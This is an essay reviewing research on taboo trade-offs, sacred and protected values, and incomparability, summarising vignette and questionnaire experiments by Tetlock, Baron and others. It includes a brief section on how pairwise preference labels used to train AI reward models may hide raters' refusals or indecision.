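# Taboo trade-offs, sacred values and hard choices in human judgment

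## What it can mean when someone refuses to choose

Most choices involve a trade-off, in which someone accepts less of one valued thing to get more of another. A tenant pays higher rent to live near work, and a hospital spends money on one ward that it could have spent on another. But people sometimes refuse an exchange outright, put off choosing between two good options, or change which option they prefer when a researcher asks the question differently, even though many theories of decision-making assume that people can trade off any two things they value. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have studied this behavior since at least the 1950s and still disagree about what it shows. Some think it shows that certain options have no ranking relative to each other. Others attribute it to error, social pressure, a moral rule, or a firm ranking in which one value always takes priority.

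An engineer has two job offers. One pays $90,000 and comes with a long commute, and the other pays $78,000 at an office around the corner. She makes lists, calls her sister and asks both companies for another week. Then a stranger offers her $50,000 to drop her oldest friend for good. She says no at once and resents being asked. She finds the job choice difficult even though she is willing to trade salary against time, but she has no difficulty refusing to trade her friendship for money.

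In *What's bad is easy*, Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007) asked 248 people to judge short proposals, ranging from growing artificial skin for burn patients to a car maker's decision to skip a recall because repairs would cost too much for the lives they would save. People found it easiest to think about the proposals they liked best and the ones they condemned most, and hardest to think about those in between. The reason for a refusal matters in practice, because someone who refuses out of conviction wants others to respect the refusal, while someone who is confused may want help.

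Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, give two reasons why people resist putting a price on some things. Some comparisons are unfamiliar, so people have neither experience nor custom to tell them how much of one value to give up for the other. In other cases, a price is insulting because people believe that making the comparison already damages the thing compared. For example, someone who seriously works out what a friendship is worth in dollars is to that extent a worse friend.

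Researchers call a value sacred when a community treats it as having unlimited importance and considers it wrong even to weigh it against ordinary goods. A protected value belongs to an individual, who says that no benefit, however large, could justify violating it. Researchers measure protected values by questionnaire. The stranger's offer is a taboo trade-off because it sets a sacred value against an ordinary one. Choosing between the two jobs is a routine trade-off, with ordinary goods on both sides. A surgeon with one liver and two dying patients faces a tragic trade-off, between two sacred values.

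### Ranking, indifference and incomparability

An exchange rate between two values is how much of one a person would give up for a set amount of the other. If the engineer would accept a pay cut of at most $3,000 a year to shorten her daily commute by ten minutes, her rate is $300 a year for each minute cut from the commute.

Standard economic theory requires that people's preferences be complete and transitive, which is a weaker requirement than a known rate of exchange for everything. Preferences are complete when, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who ranks tea above coffee but has no view on whether tea is better than, worse than or equal to a walk in the park has incomplete preferences. Preferences are transitive when a person who prefers tea to coffee, and coffee to water, also prefers tea to water.

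Indifference is the judgment that two options are exactly equally good, though it is easy to confuse with having no view. A small improvement to one option is enough to end it. A shopper may be indifferent between two identical $20 gift cards, but if one comes with an extra dime, she will take that one.

Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. In the strict sense, the word means that no positive comparison of any kind holds between them. Adding something small to one option, such as a dime, need not make it better than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* introduces the idea with the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem equal either, because a slightly improved legal career would still not beat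 the musical one.

Much of the literature uses the word "incommensurable" here, but with different meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to any pair in which neither item is better and the two are not equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang means only that the two things lack a common unit of measurement, which is a much smaller problem because they may still be comparable. Chang (2017) points out in *Hard Choices* that there is no unit for what a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each contribute to a person's well-being, yet it is clear which contributes more.

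### Six explanations

When someone refuses to choose, or stalls, at least six things could be going on:

1. She cannot rank the options, because there is no ranking to find.
2. The options are on a par, a fourth relation that Chang defends in *Hard Choices*: they are comparable, yet neither is better and they are not equal.
3. One value has absolute priority for her, so that any amount of it beats any amount of the other.
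4. She follows a rule about what she may do, whatever the results.
5. She has a preference but is unsure of it, or mistaken about it.
6. She is protecting her reputation, or bargaining.

Incomparability and parity predict much the same behavior, in that a person keeps hesitating even when offered a small bonus. They differ on whether reason can still guide the choice. Chang holds that nobody can justify picking one of two strictly incomparable options, while a person whose options are on a par may be justified in picking either. Raz thought this worry was overdone, arguing that if there are good reasons for law and good reasons for music, those reasons justify whichever career the person takes.

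Ignorance is the most ordinary explanation of a slow choice. The engineer may not know how she will feel about the commute in February. If that is the only problem, more information should solve it. *Hard Choices* describes a case where more information would not help. Someone deciding whether lemon sorbet or apple pie tastes better to her right now can taste both, leaving nothing more to find out, and still find neither better. This is a fair reason to doubt that ignorance explains every hard choice. The example doesn't show how many real hard choices ignorance does explain, since careers and medical treatments involve many more unknowns than desserts.

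People can also be wrong about their preferences even when they sound certain. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) compares some absolute statements to the claim that all apples are red, which people may accept without thinking of green ones. Someone may say that no benefit could justify the loss of a pristine rainforest without having considered a cure for malaria. Another person may say she would never trade life for money, then cross a busy street to pick up a large check. A fast refusal can therefore still be mistaken, and the test is whether the person takes it back when given a counterexample.

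Someone may also refuse a trade-off because they are following a rule about actions. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that protected values express absolute rules about what people do, not about what happens as a result. Suppose that cutting down one forest would save ten others like it. Someone who cares most about how much forest survives will cut it down. Someone who follows the rule "do not destroy forests" will refuse, and nine more forests will be lost than necessary. In Baron and Leshner's summary of earlier studies, people with protected values tend to refuse. They show more omission bias than others, meaning that they prefer harm caused by not acting to equal or smaller harm caused by acting. They also tend to call the loss of a small forest as bad as the loss of a large one, which makes more sense if they are judging whether someone broke a rule than if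 they are judging the outcome. Some say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests even if the purchase would change nothing.

A person who refuses on principle to destroy one forest to save ten may still be able to rank the outcomes. She may agree that it is better for ten forests to survive than one, and wish that a storm would flatten the one so that the ten survive. An observer can learn from her refusal what she is willing to do, but little about how she compares the outcomes.

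People may also refuse to choose because of how others would react. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) found that people who put a price on a sacred value provoke moral outrage, so anyone who privately has a price has good reason to keep quiet about it. Officials often cannot refuse, because budgets force them to make trade-offs. Fiske and Tetlock describe how officials avoid blame by delaying, passing the decision to someone else, or obscuring the trade-off. From outside, such a delay looks just like the engineer's honest indecision. Negotiators can get a better offer by calling something non-negotiable, and Baron and Leshner accept that people often make false claims of this sort as a ploy. But Lim and Baron studied protected values in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States and concluded that neither posturing nor simple strength of feeling appeared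 to produce them.

These explanations can be true at the same time. The engineer might have a rule against selling friends, sincerely believe that friendship outranks money, and also know that her sister is listening.

### Why absolute priority is a complete ranking

It is tempting to reason that if a person will not trade lives for money at any price, then for her lives and money are incomparable. The inference fails, and a small example is enough to show it. Suppose a city official holds that any loss of life outranks any sum of money. She has four road plans in front of her:

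| Plan | Deaths | Money saved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | $1 million |
| B | 0 | $5 million |
| C | 1 | $900 million |
| D | 2 | $50 billion |

She compares deaths first and looks at money only when the deaths are equal. She prefers B to A because neither plan leads to any deaths and B saves more money. She prefers A to C, and C to D, because each leads to fewer deaths than the next. Even if C saved a trillion dollars, she would still prefer A. She will turn down every offer of money for a life, quickly and without strain. Yet she can rank the plans B, A, C, D, which settles all six pairs, so her preferences are complete and transitive.

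Economists and philosophers also call this lexical or lexicographic priority, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter counts only if the first letters match. Baron and Leshner note that the exchange rate is then infinite. This is a problem for anyone averaging people's valuations of a forest, since a single infinite answer makes the average infinite, but it is a different problem from having no answer.

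A person can be able to rank every option and still have preferences that no single numerical score can represent, which may have helped to blur the two ideas. Lexicographic preference, which is complete and transitive, is the standard example, as Banerjee (2018) recounts in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*; it goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1954. Suppose the official ranks plans first by risk of death, which can take any value between zero and one, and then by money. Each level of risk would need its own stretch of the number line, long enough to hold all the sums of money, and the line does not have room for that many stretches without overlap. If the official counts whole deaths instead, a single score is possible, because every possible sum of money can be squeezed into a gap smaller than one death.

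The philosophical argument over friendship depends on the same distinction. Raz imagined someone offering a person a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. People usually respond with indignation, which Raz took to express a belief that companionship and money are incomparable, rather than a belief that companionship is better. If they believed companionship was better, he argued, they should be glad to buy it, and they are not. They would also have to believe that anyone who chooses money over companionship acts against reason, and he thought most of us, on reflection, do not believe that.

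Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, replies that incomparability is a poor explanation for indignation at being offered money for a friendship, because it is symmetric. If friendship and money cannot be compared, neither ranks above the other. Someone who finds law and the clarinet incomparable does not therefore revere the clarinet. Indignation at the offer favors friendship, so it fits better with the belief that friendship is vastly better than money, or has absolute priority over it. As for the reluctance to buy friends, Chang points out that money cannot buy a ready-made friendship. A lonely yacht owner who could exchange the yacht for a real shared history with a friend might well agree, and would be right to do so.

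I think Chang is clearly right that indignation alone is poor evidence of incomparability, but it is more doubtful whether it is good evidence of absolute priority. Raz himself observed that many people who would never sell a friendship will move far away for a better-paid job and let the friendship lapse. If friendship outranked every sum of money, taking the job would be as unthinkable as selling the friendship. People seem to object to the direct sale, which looks more like a rule about actions than a ranking of values.

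### Choices as training data

The same question comes up in building AI systems, because developers train many of them on records of people's choices. A rater, someone paid to compare AI responses, reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Developers use these marks to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score, and then adjust the AI system to produce responses that score well. The usual method treats disagreement among raters as noise around one fixed preference, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains, so enough labels should average it away. That is reasonable if raters are merely unsure, but if the two responses have no ranking, more labels only measure more exactly how people pick when they have to. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the format generally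 gives raters no way to report that they cannot compare the options. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) contrast a runaway trolley that can spare either a person's mother or 1,000 people with one that can spare either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. A person might be unable to decide in either case, out of conflict in the first and indifference in the second, and a forced answer hides the difference. Raters who follow a rule or an absolute priority do give firm answers, but a developer who fits an ordinary exchange rate to those answers will attribute to the raters a trade-off they would refuse.

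## Vignette experiments on putting a price on life, body parts and votes

Much of the evidence on taboo trade-offs comes from vignettes, short written cases that researchers ask people to judge. A typical vignette describes someone who puts a price on a kidney, a vote or a child's life. Participants then report how angry it makes them, or what they would do in that person's place. Their answers help to separate two explanations of why people refuse such trades. If they cannot rank a life against a sum of money, they should find the choice hard and lean neither way, but if they always put life first, they should find it easy, even if they hate the question.

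### When a price gives offense

Fiske and Tetlock explain taboo trade-offs by the kind of relationship a price intrudes on. In their theory, people everywhere organize their relationships in four basic ways, and even a dinner can follow any of them.

| Relationship | How it works | What people can compare | What a guest owes for dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | People give what they can and nobody keeps count | Only who belongs and who doesn't | A hug for your mother |
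| Authority ranking | Higher ranks come first | Who ranks above whom | Respect for the president who invited you |
| Equality matching | People take turns or return like for like | How many turns each person owes | A dinner in return for your colleague |
| Market pricing | People exchange things at a rate | Any mix of goods, in proportion | The bill at a restaurant |

A comparison can be easy to make and still offend people. Fiske and Tetlock imagine a car pool of four people and a newcomer who owns a Mercedes. She offers to drive every eighth time instead of every fifth because her car is more comfortable. The others could work out whether a ride in her car is worth 8/5 of a ride in theirs, much as people do when choosing which car to buy. But her offer sounds rude because a car pool runs on equal turns.

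On this account, a trade-off becomes taboo when someone brings market pricing into a relationship based on sharing, authority or equal turns. Selling a kidney puts a price on something people think they owe each other as human beings. Bribing an official puts a price on authority, and buying votes brings money into a system of one person, one vote. Fiske and Tetlock expected prices to cause the most offense in relationships based on sharing, less in those based on authority and the least in those based on equal turns. They also expected the direction of the exchange to matter. For example, people may buy a present to give away, but selling one they have received is crass.

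Cultures differ in what people may price. In parts of nineteenth-century West Africa, it was respectable to discuss how many brass rods to pay for a slave or a wife, but ridiculous to ask the price of a millet field. During the American Civil War, a rich man could pay someone else to serve in his place. If a comparison is normal in one society and shocking in another, the shock probably doesn't come from difficulty in comparing the things. Fiske and Tetlock had only pilot data for their ordering of offenses, though, and they accepted that some cultures may rank the four relationships differently.

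In this research, constitutive incommensurability is the belief that comparing two values can damage one of them. Raz had made a philosophical claim about friendship, while this is a psychological claim about what people believe and how they react. People can still rank values that are incommensurable in this sense. For example, a father who refuses to put a dollar value on his daughter has no doubt that she matters more than his car.

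Tetlock and colleagues built the idea into their sacred-value-protection model. They predicted that people would respond to a taboo trade-off with moral outrage, which combines anger, a low opinion of the person responsible and a wish to punish. They also predicted moral cleansing, meaning that people who have merely thought about such a trade-off will try to reaffirm the value it threatened. Finally, they expected observers to think worse of someone the longer he considered a taboo trade-off, even if he made the right choice in the end, which they summed up as "to compare is to destroy." This was their most unusual prediction, because most theories of decision-making count careful thought in a person's favor.

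### Fourteen deals and four political camps

In their first experiment, run between 1991 and 1994, Tetlock and colleagues asked 127 students from campus political groups to judge 14 kinds of deal. Five were routine: buying food, buying a house, and paying a cleaner, a doctor or a defense lawyer. The other nine, the taboo deals, put a price on organs for transplant, surrogate motherhood, the right to adopt an orphan, votes, citizenship, the right to a jury trial, sex, a substitute to serve one's jail sentence, and a substitute to do one's military service. The students used seven-point scales to say whether the law should permit each deal, how much it angered them and what they thought of anyone who would allow it. The researchers combined these ratings into an outrage score, which averaged 2.68 for the routine deals and 4.48 for the taboo deals.

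Reactions differed greatly by political view. The researchers found 90 students with consistent views and sorted them into 12 libertarians, 30 conservatives, 34 liberals and 14 Marxist socialists. The taboo deals outraged every group except the libertarians, who barely minded them. Socialists objected more than the others even to routine deals, and liberals objected more than conservatives to paying doctors and lawyers. Libertarians seem to compare votes with money without trouble, which is evidence against the idea that nobody can rank the two. The results fit better with a rule about what people may sell, which libertarians reject. But 12 libertarians are too few to support a firm conclusion. The researchers also chose taboo deals that Americans could not legally make, so some of the outrage may have been disapproval of breaking the law.

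To measure moral cleansing, Tetlock and colleagues asked the students whether they would help fight a fictitious ballot proposal to legalize the buying and selling of adoption rights. Half answered before they judged the deals and half afterward. Willingness to help averaged 4.35 among liberals who answered before and 5.68 among those who answered after. For conservatives, the averages were 4.48 and 5.46. The order made little difference among libertarians, who averaged about 2.1 either way, or socialists, who averaged about 5.4.

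### The hospital director

The second experiment tested the prediction about time. Tetlock and colleagues gave 228 people a story about Robert, who manages health care at a large hospital and must decide whether Johnny, aged five, gets the new liver he needs. In the taboo version, the operation would cost $1,000,000, which the hospital could spend on better equipment and on salaries to attract good doctors. In the tragic version, there is one liver and an equally sick boy of six needs it too. Robert either decides easily and quickly, or finds the decision very difficult and makes it only after long thought. The table gives the average outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, for each of the eight versions.

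| Robert's choice | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny over the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| The money over Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny over the other boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| The other boy over Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Long deliberation raised average outrage from 3.23 to 4.48 when money was at stake, but lowered it from 4.37 to 3.18 when the choice was between two boys. Ratings of whether Robert should lose his job and whether he should lose a friend followed much the same pattern.

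Most of the increase in the money cases came from the version in which Robert saves Johnny. Johnny gets his liver whether Robert decides quickly or slowly, yet outrage more than doubled when Robert took a long time. This is the experiment's best evidence that people object to weighing a life against money as well as to the result. A simpler possible explanation is that readers treat hesitation as a clue to character, since a man who needs a long time to choose a child over new equipment might choose the equipment next time. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the close call worried people. The story also varied speed and difficulty together, so the results cannot separate their effects.

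When the choice was between a child's life and a million dollars, readers strongly preferred that Robert save Johnny, so nothing here suggests that they found the two impossible to rank. When the choice was between two boys, they hardly cared which one he saved (average outrage was 3.72 for Johnny and 3.81 for the other boy), but they wanted him to take the choice seriously. They may have considered the boys' claims exactly equal, or they may have seen no ranking between them. To find out which, the researchers would have had to make one boy's claim slightly stronger and see whether readers then insisted that Robert save him.

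Readers also said how willing they were to volunteer for a campaign to increase organ donation. They were more willing after reading the cases about money (4.88) than after the cases with two boys (4.06). They were most willing when Robert had thought for a long time about the money (5.33), and whether he then saved Johnny made little difference.

Tetlock and colleagues offer two explanations for this moral cleansing, and both could be true. People may feel contaminated by the thought of the trade-off and want to show which side they are on. Or they may be reacting sensibly to a problem the questions raised, such as a movement to sell adoption rights or a shortage of livers. The hospital results count somewhat against the second explanation, because the story about two boys also involves a shortage of livers and prompted fewer offers of help. In both experiments the researchers measured only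 what people said they would do, and the effects were modest, explaining 7 or 8 percent of the variation in answers.

The same paper reports similar reactions where nobody put a price on a life. In one experiment, 330 people played insurance agents and set premiums based on each neighborhood's fire risk. Some of them then learned that the residents of the riskiest area were mostly Black. Racial liberals cut their premiums by $190 on average, compared with $22 for everyone else. Those who had used the risk figures also became more interested in events such as a rally for racial equality. In another experiment, Christian fundamentalists were the most outraged by suggestions that the life of Jesus could easily have gone differently, for example if Joseph had left Mary. They also planned to do more for religious causes in the coming year. The questions about Jesus involved no exchange, so outrage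 looks more like a general defense of convictions than a sign that two things can't be compared.

Some of the outrage may be for show. Tetlock and colleagues regard it as sincere, but they expected people to express more of it in front of others who share their beliefs. They did not test this. An earlier experiment by Tetlock and Boettger (1994), which Fiske and Tetlock describe, did vary whether people had an audience, and showed that fear of blame can be enough to make people stall. Participants played drug regulators deciding about a medicine that would save 300, 600 or 900 people, and whose side effects would kill nobody, 100 people or 300. Some decided anonymously and others had to answer for their decision in public. The second group were much more likely to postpone approving a banned drug that would kill some people and save more, even though the researchers had told them there was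 almost no chance of a safer drug appearing in the meantime. They also eagerly passed the decision to another agency when they could.

### How hard people find the choice themselves

Hanselmann and Tanner (2008), in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, asked people to make choices themselves and say how hard they were, whereas readers of the hospital story judged somebody else's decision. In their first experiment, 84 students at the University of Zurich each faced a taboo, a tragic and a routine trade-off. In one taboo case, they were in charge of a village after a flood and had money for either flood protection or a more attractive village square. In one tragic case, they ran a company that could pay for safer factories or for less pollution, but not both. The routine case was a choice between job offers. A second experiment, with 130 students, used better measures and asked how sacred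 each option was before revealing that the two were in competition.

| Average rating | Taboo | Routine | Tragic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, first experiment (1 to 7) | 2.34 | 2.89 | 5.25 |
| Difficulty, second experiment (1 to 7) | 3.11 | 3.77 | 4.64 |
| Negative feelings, first experiment (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 2.90 | 4.75 |
| Negative feelings, second experiment (1 to 5) | 2.07 | 1.86 | 2.74 |

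In both experiments, people found the taboo choices easier than the routine one but felt slightly worse about them. In the second experiment, the difference in feelings was small enough to be due to chance. Tragic choices were the hardest and the most upsetting. Distress and difficulty are therefore distinct, and researchers who assume that an upset respondent is undecided will often be wrong.

The evidence that taboo choices are easier than routine ones is weaker than it appears from the averages, because Hanselmann and Tanner used only one routine case, the job offer, and the gap depended on the topic. In the first experiment, students found the taboo case about worker safety about as difficult as the job offer (2.85 against 2.89), and the flood case accounted for nearly all of the difference. In the second, most of the difference came from worker safety. Tragic choices received high difficulty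 ratings for both topics in both experiments, so that result is more secure.

Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to judge 22 proposals, of which 18 were potentially taboo and four were neutral rewrites. For instance, one proposal has an insurance company charge Black customers more than white ones, and its neutral version has the company charge smokers more than non-smokers. Among the 13 proposals that people disliked most, those that drew stronger disapproval tended to be easier to judge, with a correlation of -0.80 between disapproval and difficulty.

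The researchers also asked anyone who was undecided or opposed to name the smallest personal saving that would win their approval. For the potentially taboo proposals, 46 percent of responses amounted to a refusal, compared with 12 percent for the neutral ones. People refused by writing zero, leaving the line blank while objecting to the question, or naming absurd sums, as high as ten billion dollars. Those who named larger absurd sums also tended to disapprove more strongly on other questions. They seem to have used the dollar figure to express how bad the proposal was, rather than a saving they would accept.

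Lichtenstein and colleagues tested whether people who easily condemn a proposal would disapprove less if they thought harder about it. Of 719 students at the University of Texas, some had to memorize a seven-digit number while they read, and some read the proposals with the sentences in scrambled order. Neither change had much effect on disapproval. In a further experiment, telling people to think hard made no difference. The researchers concluded that people find the worst proposals easy to judge because they don't need the details to know that such proposals are wrong. This is plausible, but the test was weak because the number and the scrambling barely changed how difficult people said the proposals were, so they may not have changed how hard people thought.

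Lichtenstein and colleagues had also hoped to separate taboos from disapproval, but they could not, because their six measures of disapproval were almost perfectly correlated across the proposals. At least in these answers, a taboo may just be very strong disapproval.

Neither team reran the hospital story, so these studies support the broader account of taboo trade-offs but do not directly replicate the effect of long deliberation. They do count against incomparability in taboo cases. A person who sees no ranking between flood protection and a prettier square has no reason to find the choice easy or to lean toward flood protection, as nearly all of the Zurich students did. Absolute priority explains both the ease and the preference, because a city official who compares deaths before money can stop at the first difference she finds. Hanselmann and Tanner similarly suggest that a sacred value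 can work as a shortcut, giving people one sufficient reason to choose and sparing them the weighing.

But a strong ordinary preference would also make these choices easy. Someone who is willing to trade safety against beauty may still see immediately that a village which has just flooded needs flood protection more than new paving. To distinguish a strong preference from a sacred value, researchers have to raise the ordinary side of the trade-off, or shrink the sacred side, until people either switch or show that they never will, but these vignettes offered one fixed bargain at a time. Following a rule such as "never sell a life" would also produce the same quick refusals, so the ease of a taboo choice rules out some explanations but doesn't identify the right one.

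### Redescribing the deal

Tetlock's review *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as a routine or tragic one. A change of wording should not have this effect if a value has absolute priority. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* gives examples of both kinds of redescription. A speaker can make a trade-off seem routine by talking vaguely about "costs and benefits" and not mentioning money and lives together, or tragic by presenting the sale of organs as the only way to save patients' lives.

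Someone who puts life above money can consistently accept organ sales once she believes that they save lives, because lives are then at stake on both sides. Tetlock and colleagues report that people softened their opposition to organ markets when they became convinced that the markets would save lives, that the poor would get help to buy organs, and that the poor would not have to sell their own out of desperation. Describing a trade-off in vague language gives no such reason to accept it. If someone rejects trading lives for money but accepts the same trade when it is called "cost-benefit analysis", she has either failed to notice the trade-off or holds the value less absolutely than she says. However, Fiske and Tetlock mention an experiment in which assurances that everyone involved was reasonably well off reduced outrage over selling organs and adoption rights, but not by much.

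Organizations use the same methods on their customers. In *From the Commercial to the Communal* (McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock, 2012), 32 students judged nine marketing plans for either a church or a credit union. They found child care for members' families about equally acceptable from both, but a rebranding campaign much more acceptable from the credit union (5.53, with higher scores meaning more acceptable) than from the church (3.47). McGraw and his co-authors then tested whether churches and drug companies could calm people by describing commercial practices in the language of community. This worked best when people were not watching the organization's motives closely, or when they needed the product. When people were alert to persuasion, openly commercial explanations worked better than communal ones.

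That pattern suggests that a taboo depends partly on what people notice. Every hospital budget trades money against lives somewhere, and most people accept this as long as nobody says so explicitly. A vignette states the trade-off in a few sentences and gives readers little else to think about, so it probably produces more outrage than the same decision would during a working day.

People also avoid some of these comparisons in their own shopping. McGraw, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *The price of not putting a price on love*, studied purchases for weddings and funerals. When an item symbolized love, people chose more expensive versions over cheaper ones that appealed to them equally. They also searched less for low prices and were less willing to negotiate. They still paid a finite price for the ring or the urn, so they did not treat love as infinitely valuable. Their reluctance to haggle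 fits the idea that comparing feels disloyal better than the idea that love has absolute priority.

### Whether putting a value to use weakens it

The phrase "to compare is to destroy" could also be literally true, if people care less about a value after seeing others use it for profit. Ruttan and Nordgren tested a version of this in seven studies in 2021. Participants saw companies and other organizations promote values such as patriotism or diversity for their own benefit, as Ethical Systems' *Rachel Ruttan on Business’ Role in Eroding Sacred Values* recounts.

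In one study described in *Instrumental use erodes sacred values* (Ruttan, 2021), people who saw a "Happy Earth Day" post from NASCAR, the stock car racing organization, afterward had less respect for Earth Day than people who saw a similar post from a conservation group. In another, people who read a fictional report about organizations that ran environmental campaigns for profit became less likely to donate to an environmental cause. Ruttan argues that people are supposed to pursue such values for their own sake, and that seeing a value used for profit changes their sense of which uses of it are proper.

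These results seem to conflict with moral cleansing. The students who had just judged the sale of votes and organs became more willing to defend the threatened value, while Ruttan and Nordgren's participants became less willing to support it. One possible reason is that people see an open offer to buy a baby as an attack and rally against it. A racing company that celebrates Earth Day appears to be on the same side, so the value may become a little more ordinary without people resisting. Neither team tested this explanation. Researchers could test it by showing the same people one of their values under open attack in one condition and in friendly commercial use in another, then counting actual donations in both.

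## Questionnaire experiments on whether absolute values stay absolute

Unlike the vignettes, questionnaires on protected values can show whether a larger benefit or a smaller harm would change someone's mind. Researchers ask people whether any benefit could justify an action, then test those who say no by asking for exceptions, shrinking the harm or changing the form of the question. Many of them then accept some trade-offs. Researchers disagree about whether these people were mistaken, were speaking loosely or gave in to pressure.

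### A rule about actions and what follows from it

Baron and Spranca derived several predictions from their idea that protected values are rules about actions. Someone whose rule is "do not destroy forests" should care less than other people about how much forest disappears, a pattern researchers call quantity insensitivity. She should also show omission bias, because the rule does not require her to save forests. And she should refuse to take part in destroying them even when her refusal changes nothing.

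A city official who gives avoiding deaths absolute priority over saving money cares a great deal whether one person dies or two. She also ranks a death the city caused the same as one it failed to prevent. People who ignore quantity, or who prefer harm by omission to harm by action, are therefore more likely to be following a rule than ranking outcomes.

Lim and Baron tested these predictions by asking students in three countries about 20 actions, such as exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. The table compares students who would allow an action they opposed if the benefits were great enough with students who would not allow it under any circumstances.

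| Statement | Agreement among those who would allow exceptions | Agreement among those who would not |
|---|---|---|
| It is wrong to own any investment in a company or government that does this | 51% | 84% |
| This would be wrong even in a country where everyone thought it was fine | 62% | 87% |
| People who say anyone needs to do this are just looking out for themselves | 60% | 85% |
| It is worse if twice as many people do this | 50% | 36% |

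The evidence for a duty not to take part is clear, but the evidence for quantity insensitivity is weaker, since respondents who gave absolute answers still thought that numbers matter in more than a third of cases. Quantity insensitivity also occurs outside protected values. Baron (1997) observes in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* that people often judge how valuable something is by how important it seems, whatever the amount.

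Students in different countries treated different values as absolute. Among the Singaporeans, 9 percent absolutely opposed banning art that some people find offensive, compared with 37 percent of the Americans. Using race in university admissions was absolutely opposed by 81 percent of the Singaporeans and 62 percent of the Americans. Lim and Baron attribute most such differences to government policy and local tradition, so people seem to learn at least some of their absolute rules from their society.

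### What the vaccine question measures

Most of the evidence on omission bias comes from questions in which acting and not acting lead to the same kind of harm. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) showed that people often judge a harmful act more severely than a harmful failure to act, even when the intentions and results are the same. *Protected values and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1999) found in three experiments that this bias was larger when the harm violated a protected value.

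One of their questions, which Baron and Leshner also used, concerns an epidemic that will kill 1,000 children. A vaccination program would prevent those deaths, but the vaccine would kill 100 children. Participants say whether they would start the program, and then give their threshold, the largest number of vaccine deaths at which they would still start it.

Someone who only counts deaths will vaccinate as long as the vaccine kills fewer than 1,000 children, so her threshold is 999. Someone with a threshold of 200 would let 1,000 children die of the disease rather than kill 201 with the vaccine, so she treats each vaccine death as roughly as bad as five disease deaths. Someone with a threshold of zero will not kill one child to save 1,000. Researchers divide the threshold by 1,000, giving scores of 0.999, 0.2 and 0, and interpret a lower score as more omission bias.

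Because there are children's lives on both sides, a person who simply puts life above money has no reason to refuse. A refusal fits a rule against killing much better, but only an answer of zero fits a rule without exceptions. A person who answers 200 gives extra weight to harm she causes but is still willing to trade it off against other harm. Across eight questions of this type, average scores in Baron and Leshner's groups were mostly between 0.4 and 0.5. People with more protected values tended to have lower scores, but the correlation was modest (-0.35).

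A low score can also have an ordinary explanation. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, mention an unpublished study in which they also found the link between protected values and low thresholds, and asked people for their reasons. Few cited a prohibition. Asked whether to give up 100 square miles of national park to save 1,000 square miles of forest elsewhere, people often said the park might have historical or sentimental value. They may have thought the parkland was worth more per acre.

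### Asking people for exceptions

Baron and Leshner suspected that many people who say "never" have not stopped to think of exceptions. In their first experiment, an interviewer read 13 actions to 50 students, who said whether each was never acceptable, however great the benefits, or acceptable if the benefits were great enough. They chose "never" 57 percent of the time, ranging from 28 percent for eating tuna when the fishing boats kill dolphins to 90 percent for a company dumping its trash in a river.

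The interviewer then asked participants to go back and imagine benefits that would make each action acceptable. They managed this for about half of their absolute answers, but only 23 percent of the counterexamples led them to change the answer, so they gave up 10 percent of their absolute answers in all. A student who describes a benefit that would justify cutting down an old forest, but still says that no benefit could, may be contradicting herself, or she may be using "never" loosely, as people do when they say they never eat dessert.

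The second experiment gave 50 people online a wider choice of answers about 15 actions. In 38 percent of their answers, they said they could not imagine any situation in which the action would be acceptable, and in 28 percent they called it unacceptable as a general rule but would make exceptions if they were sure enough. The participants and some of the actions differed from those in the first experiment, so the drop from 57 to 38 percent is only suggestive. Still, a question with just two answers probably records many rules of thumb as absolute values.

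In the third experiment, 44 people had this wider choice and were also asked for counterexamples. They found one for 34 percent of the absolute answers that the researchers challenged. They gave up the absolute answer in 40 percent of the cases where they found a counterexample, compared with 5 percent where they did not. This does not prove that the counterexamples changed their minds, since people who are less committed to a value may also find exceptions more easily. The overall share of absolute answers fell only from 57 to 54 percent, because people became absolute about some actions that the researchers had not challenged.

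People seem to change their answers to these questions even when nobody challenges them. Bartels (2007), in *Accounting for Some of the Flexiblity of Morally-Motivated Judgment and Decision Making*, reports asking students the same 23 questions twice in one academic quarter. The correlation between first and second answers to the same question averaged only 0.35. Some people who seem to yield to a counterexample could therefore have changed their answers without it.

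Baron and Leshner's fourth experiment deals with this problem by challenging only some of the answers. About half of the 63 participants were in groups that had to think of counterexamples for four of eight items. Absolute answers fell from 48 to 34 percent on the challenged items but barely changed on the others, going from 46 to 47 percent. Wavering would have affected both sets of items, so the challenge itself must have had an effect. Its effect on omission bias was much smaller. In the same groups, the average threshold score went from 0.41 to 0.42 on challenged items and fell from 0.40 to 0.36 on unchallenged ones. The researchers count this as an effect of the challenge, but most of the difference comes from the drop on unchallenged items.

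People were challenged on 51 absolute answers. In 18 cases they could not think of an exception, and none of those answers changed. In the other 33 they thought of one, then gave up the absolute answer 17 times and kept it 16 times. Twenty of the 33 exceptions accepted a loss for a larger gain of the same kind, such as letting some species die out to save more species. Only nine involved a different kind of benefit, such as saving human lives.

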